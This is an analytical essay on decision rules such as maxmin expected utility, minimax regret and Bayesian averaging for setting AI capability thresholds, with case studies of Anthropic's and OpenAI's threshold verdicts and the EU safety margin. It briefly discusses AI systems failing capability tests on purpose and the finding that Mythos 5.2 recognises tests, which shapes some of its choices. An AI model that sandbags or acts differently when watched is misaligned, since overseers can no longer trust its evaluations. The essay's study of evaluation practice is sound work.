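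If removing a state leaves the decision unchanged, nobody needs to argue about that state. If the decision changes, the evaluator should say how the state could come about and what evidence would rule it out. For deliberate failure, a comparison of matched tasks in test-like and realistic settings would be relevant evidence. The evaluator should apply the same standard to adding states as to removing them, and should do so before seeing the score, when nobody yet knows which states will affect the decision.

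### Rules between the average and the worst case

An evaluator who can't settle on one exact probability can still use a set of probability distributions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis in 1989 to a rule that does this, called maxmin expected utility. In terms of losses, the evaluator works out each action's expected loss under every distribution in the set and chooses the action whose largest expected loss is smallest. The rule is the same as ordinary Bayesian averaging when the set contains one distribution, and the same as minimax loss when it contains every possible distribution.

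One way to build the set is to leave some belief unassigned. Suppose an evaluator puts the probability of danger at 4% but isn't sure that the reasoning behind this figure is right, and therefore leaves 5% of belief unassigned. In the worst case, all of the unassigned belief belongs to danger:

highest probability of danger = 0.95 × 4% + 5% = 8.8%.

With 5% of belief unassigned, the highest probability is 0.95 × 4% + 5% = 8.8%, which is below the break-even probability of 10%. Ordinary safeguards have an expected loss of at most 0.88, compared with 1 for strict safeguards, so the evaluator chooses ordinary ones. With 10% of belief unassigned, the highest probability is 0.90 × 4% + 10% = 13.6%. The expected loss from ordinary safeguards could then be as high as 1.36, so the evaluator chooses strict ones.

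The evaluator can now see that the decision changes when 6.25% of belief is unassigned, though few people could say with confidence whether their own doubt was 5% or 10%. Extreme states also have less influence than under minimax loss, because together they can receive no more than the unassigned share of belief. This limit on their probability helps only if their loss is also limited. If an unassigned 5% could belong to a state with a loss of 1,000, it would add 50 to the expected loss.

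Manski mentions a similar rule, which minimises the largest average regret, for people who only partly know the probabilities. In this example it leads to the same choices, except that the switch to strict safeguards comes at about 7% instead of 6.25%.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another intermediate approach for macroeconomic policy. The decision maker starts with a reference model and guards against the worst model within a certain statistical distance of it. This suits people who expect their model to have only small errors. Manski's objection that such neighbourhoods may not contain the truth applies here.

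Such distances pose a further problem for capability tests. Armstrong notes that a popular class of them ties the allowance for error to the variability of the data, which may not match anyone's beliefs about the error. Under the chi-squared distance, a common choice, a neighbourhood just wide enough to allow a 15-point gap at a test rate of 12% would allow only about 4.6 points at a test rate of 1%, because results that are nearly all failures vary less. If an AI system were failing on purpose, its low test rate would shrink the allowance even though the actual error was large.

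### When the safety argument itself is wrong

The unassigned belief in the example stands for the chance that the evaluator's reasoning has failed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this chance can matter more than the risk that an argument estimates. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

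When a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X if A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

One chance in a thousand may understate the probability that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. They also cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding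 and transcription.

They divide the possible failures into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct).

For a capability evaluation, the theory might be an account of what makes someone capable of an attack, and the model would connect that account to a particular test. The calculations include the grading code. If the three probabilities were 98%, 97% and 99.9%, the whole argument would have about a 95% chance of being sound.

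Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an argument can make the risk estimate too high, but they point out that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also say that the correction matters little when the estimated risk is moderate, such as a change from 10% to 10.001%. That is true if flaws are very rare, but if there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, the correction can be large even for moderate risks.

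Bloomfield and colleagues worked out how large it can be for software that controls hazardous equipment. Suppose an expert has doubt x about a claim that the probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the claim is true and 100% if it is false, so

highest probability of failure = (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

If the expert is 95% sure that harm has at most a 1% chance, the highest possible probability of harm is 5.95%. With the losses in the table, this would still justify ordinary safeguards, and so would any level of trust above about 91%. But if the loss from missing a danger were 100 times the loss from strict safeguards, the break-even probability would be 1%. This argument could then never be enough, because even complete trust in it would only lower the highest probability to 1%. To justify ordinary safeguards, the evaluator would have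 to be about 99.1% sure of a stronger claim, such as a chance of at most 0.1%.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is hard to meet. To show that the probability of failure is below one in 100,000, an expert would have to be more than 99.999% sure of an even stronger claim. They doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe an expert who did.

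Bishop and colleagues found that successful tests can lower the bound quickly. An expert who is 99% sure that the probability of failure is below 0.05% has a bound of about 1.05% before any testing. After 50 tests without a failure, the bound drops to 0.057%, because software certain to fail would have failed the first test. No amount of testing lowers the bound below the original 0.05% unless the expert also allows some chance that the software is perfect.

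This only works if the tests represent real use and detect every failure. Doubt about those assumptions remains, and Bishop and colleagues think it is generally harder to quantify than doubt from limited testing.

A second, independent argument can lower the highest probability of harm. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the highest probability of harm falls from 5.95% to about 1.2%. But if 2 percentage points of each 5% come from a flaw that would affect both arguments, such as a shared grader, it falls only to about 3.1%. A capability test and a trial with real users would be closer to independent than two analyses of the same test, which share much more than a grader.

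More recent work relies less on a single number. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess probability alongside the logic of the argument, challenges from critics and the remaining risks.

### The Bayesian case against worst-case rules

Bayesians argue that a worst-case rule still relies on probabilities but leaves them unstated. In many problems, the rule makes the same choice as a Bayesian with a particular "worst-case" distribution, and Che and colleagues use this equivalence to solve theirs. In the loss table, minimax loss leads to the same choice as certainty that the system is dangerous. When the developer can divide the release, minimax regret corresponds to a probability of danger of exactly 10%. If the loss from missing a danger were 100 instead of 10, the probability would be 1%. This probability depends only on the losses, not on evidence about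 the AI system, so a Bayesian sees no reason to act on it.

Worst-case rules also don't account for how often the worst case happens. Suppose 4% of the systems that reach a certain score are dangerous. Over 100 such systems, ordinary safeguards would have an expected total loss of 40, while strict safeguards, which a worst-case rule would always choose, would have a loss of 100.

James Berger, a Bayesian, objects to Wald's whole method of judging rules by their average performance over all the results a test might produce. He argues that once the evaluator has a score, only the state is still unknown, so the evaluator should average over states and ignore the scores that didn't occur. He calls Wald's approach "rather bizarre" from this point of view.

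Bayesians also reject the claim that averaging is reckless. Averaging can include severe harm in the losses, and doubt about the argument through the formula that Ord and colleagues use. Someone who takes both seriously will often choose strict safeguards. An evaluator who uses only the most likely value has not averaged properly. When Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts about a safety system, the main group was about 90% sure that the system's probability of failure was below 1%. Yet the average of their beliefs was about 1%, because a small chance of being badly wrong raises the average a lot.

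If a claimed harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it will dominate an average, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this is not really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. Minimax loss is more exposed to this problem than averaging is, because it gives an extreme claim full weight however improbable it is.

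Manski has two replies to Berger. The first is that people must choose a study's design before any results exist, so they have to consider results that may never occur. Berger accepts this for study design, and it also applies to an evaluator who fixes a pass mark in advance. The second is that people often have no credible prior distribution.

The calculation for 100 systems is open to a similar reply, because it requires someone to know the 4% rate and assumes that the developer can continue after each loss. If 4% of systems are dangerous, a developer who releases 100 systems under ordinary safeguards has a 98% chance of releasing at least one dangerous system. If that one mistake were catastrophic, the average over 100 releases would matter little. A Bayesian would correctly answer that the loss should then be much larger than 10, but a larger loss lowers the break-even probability into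 the range that experts estimate badly.

The Bayesian objections to a worst-case rule are very strong when the rule covers every conceivable state. They are weaker when it covers only the probabilities that informed people can defend, because that set reflects evidence and more evidence can narrow it. The best approach for most threshold decisions is therefore to start with averaging, find the range of defensible probabilities, and use the worst case only if that range includes the break-even point.

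| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| The only doubt comes from the number of tasks | An error rate based on the costs of the two mistakes |
| A record of past validity gaps exists for similar systems | Bayesian average |
| All defensible probabilities are on the same side of the break-even point | Bayesian average, using any of them |
| Defensible probabilities are on both sides, harm is irreversible and strict safeguards are affordable | Maxmin expected utility over those probabilities |
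| No probability is defensible, but evidence limits the gap and strict safeguards are affordable | Minimax loss over the identified range |
| Both mistakes are costly and no probability is defensible | Minimax regret, dividing the release only if this limits the harm |
| Attackers can choose how to use the system | The worst case over their methods, with one of the other rules for the validity gap |
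| No evidence limits the gap | No pass mark on this test; a decision from other evidence |

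## How developers and regulators decide when a capability cannot be ruled out

Developers seldom name the decision rule they follow, so readers have to infer it from what the developers measured and what they did next.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any system that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below that threshold for ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was harder to classify. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any system they had tried. Neither finding showed that a novice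 could build a weapon with its help, but Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule this out and released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while it kept investigating.

The doubt was about what better scores on proxy tasks meant for a real attempt, and running the same tasks many more times would not have resolved it. Sampling error was probably not the main problem, since the improvement over the older system was clear.

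The stricter safeguards imposed only a modest burden. The most important were classifiers, AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to require a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests. It also kept the option of returning to ordinary safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need the stricter ones. Because the drawbacks were small, an evaluator who weighs outcomes by their probability and one who considers only the worst case would probably have made the same choice. For example, if missing a danger is ten times as bad as being needlessly strict, a 10% probability of danger is enough for the first evaluator to choose the stricter safeguards.

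After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next most advanced system whether or not it had established that they were necessary, so the decision did not depend on a pass mark. It wanted the safeguards working before they were needed, and it expected to improve them through use. Test results still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time as that system, showed smaller gains on the weapons-related tests, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary safeguards.

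*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from May 2025, criticises Anthropic for announcing that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 without having publicly defined that level. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but there was no public definition when Opus 4 came out. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. This is partly fair, because a revision in March 2025 had added a higher danger level for systems that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. But a company that hasn't said what the next safeguards would involve or cost has an obvious incentive to conclude that they aren't necessary yet.

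### How Anthropic moved from fixed margins to arguments

The 2023 policy also set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the systems Anthropic tested and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one. The October 2024 revision also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a system is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

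These are good reasons to distrust the number six, but weaker reasons to have no number. Anyone who judges a system to be "sufficiently far" from a threshold is still using a margin, and without a stated number, outsiders can't see how large it is or whether it was the same for the previous system.

The February 2026 revision went further. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its systems approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them, and a long laboratory trial failed to resolve this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic could still add safeguards of its own, but the uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to do the same. It also cited political hostility to regulation and higher-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had for instance described security against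 the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. The main recommendation is that a developer should give a "strong argument" that its system will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

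The new policy changes the decision problem as well as the paperwork. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to decide whether a system's own risk was acceptable. It now also gives weight to a scenario in which careful developers pause, careless ones continue, and the world ends up less safe. Adding a scenario where restraint does great harm can reverse a decision based on worst cases, as it did in the invented example. Anthropic writes that this has not happened but is likely enough to prepare for. It doesn't estimate the probability or the harm, so a reader can't tell how much the possibility should count against a pause.

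Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months that explain whether the benefits of its systems justify the risks. This explanation is the closest thing in its policy to a stated loss. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. The board and the company's trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway. Outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a system that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a disputed judgement about biological weapons would not trigger one by itself. The trust can, however, request a review at any time.

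### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the higher biological threshold

By September 2026, Anthropic distinguished two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 resembles the level that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4, and Anthropic now treats its leading systems as having reached it. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons. A system reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

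Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on five automated evaluations, of which the first three concern CB-1 and the last two concern CB-2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying system with different safeguards.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Level Anthropic considered notable | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
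| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts' average, 0.221 | Yes |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | All criteria met for 1 of 10 viruses | All 10, by at least one method | No |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | 75th percentile | Yes |
| Predicting which altered viral shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | The protein model's score | Yes |

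Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic still concluded that it was below CB-2. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the tests are "necessary but insufficient" indicators. High scores couldn't show that the system was dangerous, although a low score could have helped to rule that out.

Sampling error had little effect on Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts at the RNA task, and the human standard is also uncertain. With 57 participants, the 75th percentile of all such people could plausibly fall anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of this group. But the system's average on the prediction half of the task was above the group's 90th percentile. More attempts would have made the figures more precise without changing the conclusion.

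The verdict rested mainly on the judgment of experts, who worked with the system on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's systems a 4.

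This record offers limited reassurance. If three experts drawn at random all give ratings below 4, the exact 95% upper limit for the share of such experts who would give a 4 is 63%. If ten experts all did so, the limit would be 26%. Adding more experts who rate below 4 would lower this limit further, but it would not show whether an expert's rating after a few sessions predicts what a determined team could achieve in a year.

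Anthropic also asked whether generalists with AI could match specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were microbiologists who did not. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans. The organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees.

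This result is troubling for a threshold defined by the replacement of experts, but it is weak evidence. With two specialist teams among five, the specialists would take both top places by chance one time in ten, so no ranking could have been significant at the 5% level. A specialist with a doctorate also has much less expertise than a world-leading expert.

Anthropic ultimately based its decision on weaknesses it considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 seldom proposed anything that reviewers found new. It built on weak plans instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported findings in the scientific literature, and presented guesses as firm estimates. To notice these mistakes, a team would need much of the expertise that the system is supposed to replace.

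Anthropic acknowledges a gap in this reasoning. The experts generally used an earlier version of the system, from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version than in the finished system. It kept its verdict because it saw similar weaknesses in the finished system, but with somewhat less confidence. It did not estimate how much better the finished system might have done.

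Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected that so much depended on perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected weak elicitation on the RNA task, where they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the AI system's resources. Anthropic's results partly support this suspicion. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in another version of the task, which gave it eight earlier reports with their scores, twice as many tokens and a time limit of 24 hours instead of two. Because this version provided both more information and a larger budget, the results don't show how much the budget alone would have helped. A higher score would hardly have changed the verdict, since Anthropic had already decided that high scores on this task were not enough.

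The reviewers' complaint about independent checking is more serious. Outside organisations supplied some of the evidence, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task. But the reviewers found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the overall biological judgement against the unpublished evidence, as outsiders had for some other risks. Checking the test scores is not enough, because the verdict depends on how much weight to give four weaknesses.

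Anthropic put wider biological safeguards on the system anyway, stricter than those on its less capable Claude Opus 5. When one of its own products reaches CB-2, Anthropic's policy is to extend existing protections to more kinds of use and brief policymakers on the most worrying threats. Much of that extension was therefore already in place. A finding that the system had crossed CB-2 would have mattered more as a signal to others, because at that level Anthropic recommends that all AI developers protect their systems against well-resourced attackers.

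Reporting a threshold as "not crossed" while applying stricter safeguards makes sense if the report reflects only what is likely and the safeguards also reflect the losses from being wrong. An evaluator might think there is a 20% chance that the system is above the danger level, and that omitting needed safeguards would be ten times as bad as applying unneeded ones. The system is then probably below the danger level, but the expected loss is still lower with the safeguards. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, though a worst-case rule would have led to the same action. Without a stated probability or estimate of the losses, outsiders can't tell which rule Anthropic used or predict what it will do when safeguards are more expensive.

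### When missing evidence counts as safety

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards a finding of "not crossed". To show that a system has crossed the threshold, a developer needs evidence about the whole path to a weapon, and testing that path from end to end would be unethical. The developer can show that it hasn't by pointing to just one step where the system is weak or the evidence is uncertain. This bias can arise even when everyone acts in good faith.

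On a simulated influence campaign, the version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both objections are reasonable, but a test on simulated people may understate manipulation as easily as overstate it. An evaluator who discounts high scores because a test has poor validity should also discount low scores from the same test.

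The article proposes adding warning levels below the main threshold, based on things a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes or how often people have to correct the AI system. The developer would commit to each level and its response in advance, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to avoid escalating. This would not remove the validity gap, because how time saved in an exercise relates to real weapons work is a guess. A warning level set too low would also cause disruption for little benefit, but the response to an intermediate level can be modest, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

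Results from November 2026 show what such a level could look like. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further upgrade. Fable is open to everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic again found that the system fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the system still made subtle errors of judgement.

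If Anthropic had set a warning level at ten working days, the new system would have exceeded it. Because it set none, readers know the figure nearly doubled but not whether that should worry them. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed it. He doubts the method would give advance warning of a real jump in capability.

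Mythos 5.2 also recognises tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), prompted by the same release, examines Anthropic's audits of the system's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the system's internal workings linked its recognition of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. These audits concern behaviour rather than dangerous skills, but an evaluator correcting a capability score would need the same estimate, because the rate at which a system recognises tests does not show what it would have done if it had not recognised them.

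### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise. AI could cross it by doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If effective compute used to grow ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold, but Mowshowitz disagrees. He cites an estimate by METR, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Taken at face value, the best estimate is just below the danger level of 2 and the upper end is well above it. An evaluator could not prove from this evidence either that the system had crossed the threshold or that it had not, so the decision depends on which of the two the evaluator requires proof of.

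But the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. In July 2026 it also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. METR's estimate could therefore be correct even if the threshold has not been crossed. Better data would narrow the 1.9-to-3 range but would not determine which quantity the policy should use.

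Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to define. It revised the threshold in April and again in July, and revised its CB-2 threshold in May. Each change may have been an improvement, but when a company redefines a danger level while its systems are close to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a system passed because it is safe or because the definition changed. Anthropic could limit this problem by reporting the verdict under both definitions for one release.

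### OpenAI's Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A system is Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

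In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a system still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI published no scores, so readers can't tell whether the main doubt came from too few attempts or from the difference between test targets and real ones. Both are likely under the definition of Critical, because showing success against "many" systems requires a large sample, and showing it against critical systems in real use requires targets that a responsible developer can't simply attack.

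OpenAI's response applied to its internal use of Astra as well as to a future release. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements and planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

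This amounts to treating the system as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise, at least where the precautions are reversible. Delaying some internal work for a few weeks does much less harm than losing control of a system that can break into critical infrastructure, and the delay leaves time to collect better evidence. "Cannot rule out" would have been a much weaker justification for a permanent ban.

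The Astra and Mythos 5.1 announcements may reflect similar levels of doubt, even though they sound like opposite findings. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". If there were a 20% chance that a system crossed the threshold, a developer that requires proof of safety would report that it could not rule the capability out, while one that reports the more likely answer would say the system falls short. Comparing the two announcements therefore requires knowing which standard of proof each company used.

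### The European safety margin

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must sort serious risks into measurable tiers, defined at least in terms of capabilities. They must also apply a safety margin, which these verdicts mostly lack, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of the risk, its assessment, and the measures meant to reduce it.

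The code's example for the sources of risk is a system that becomes more capable after the assessment. Its examples for the assessment are weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, and its example for the safeguards is that someone may get round them. Both assessment examples bear on the validity gap, so under the code, running more attempts is not enough, although it doesn't separate sampling error from model uncertainty by name. Elsewhere it requires evaluations to be internally and externally valid and reproducible.

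The code gives no formula for the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk. In the invented example, separate margins for later improvement and the validity gap brought the limit on the test rate down to 2%. Another company might allow 3 percentage points for both together and set the limit at 17%. The code doesn't specify which limit is right, and a regulator objecting to the smaller margin would need evidence about past gaps. That evidence would be easier to collect if companies had to publish each part of the margin separately.

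Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds in its early warning evaluations to allow for growth in capabilities between tests. These thresholds also protect against weak elicitation only if Google DeepMind sets them low enough to cover both. Suppose the danger level is 20% and the alert threshold is 15%, because capabilities typically rise by 5 points between tests. If the tests also understate real ability by 5 points, that error uses up the whole margin and leaves no room for growth before the next test.

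Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet the European code. In its published reasons for the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, it describes several uncertainties that a margin should cover, including the weaker test version and the limits of short exercises. It doesn't quantify any of them or the margin itself.

### Thresholds based on explicit risk estimates

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from acceptable levels of harm, which would make developers state more of their reasoning. CB-2 is a useful test case because Anthropic has already specified the scale of harm as events at least as bad as COVID-19.

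Suppose society accepts at most 1,000 extra expected deaths a year from one AI system, and a successful attack would kill 10 million people. The system can then add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a successful attack. If ten capable teams made an attempt each year, the system could raise each team's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000.

No one could test for that directly, because it would take about 300,000 trials without a success. The main objection to risk thresholds is that developers would have to rely instead on indirect evidence about particular steps and on experts' estimates of how those steps combine.

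The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. If a capable team made an attempt only once in ten years, the acceptable increase would be 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a hundred times higher. A developer might spend months improving an estimate of the system's abilities by a factor of two without examining the number of attackers. Governments probably know more about that number than AI companies do.

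The figure of 1,000 deaths is also a value judgement, and a company has no special authority to make it. Anthropic avoids the problem by describing the remaining risk in words. In 2026 it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It is a good sign that doubt about its own reasoning could raise the rating. But readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten, which they would need to know to judge whether the benefits still justified the risk.

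### The case for judgement over formulas

Developers have reasonable grounds for resisting formulas, partly because tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic no longer runs many of its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent systems have exceeded the best human scores. It argues that its biological tests cover bounded tasks and may miss the risk from general improvements that make research more productive. A pass mark for such a test would look objective but omit much of what matters. Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a system accepting bad plans too readily.

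Judgement can also be faster than applying a formula. OpenAI decided to restrict Astra after a few days of testing. If it had needed to agree on an identified range first, the system would have kept running under the old controls in the meantime. A formula also depends on its inputs, and a validity gap of 15 points with no evidence behind it could mislead people more than a statement that the gap is unknown.

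These arguments count against letting one score decide, but a developer that uses judgement can still write down what it is judging. Anthropic already sets levels of notable performance for its automated tests. It could do something similar for its expert reviews by stating beforehand which weaknesses would have to disappear, and in whose opinion, for the verdict to change. It could also ask the experts for a probability that the system is above the threshold and publish the range of their answers, which would help even if the range were wide. If every answer for Mythos 5.1 had been between 1% and 5%, the dispute would be mainly about how bad a mistake would be. If the answers had ranged from 2% to 60%, the next step would be to find out what the most worried experts had seen.
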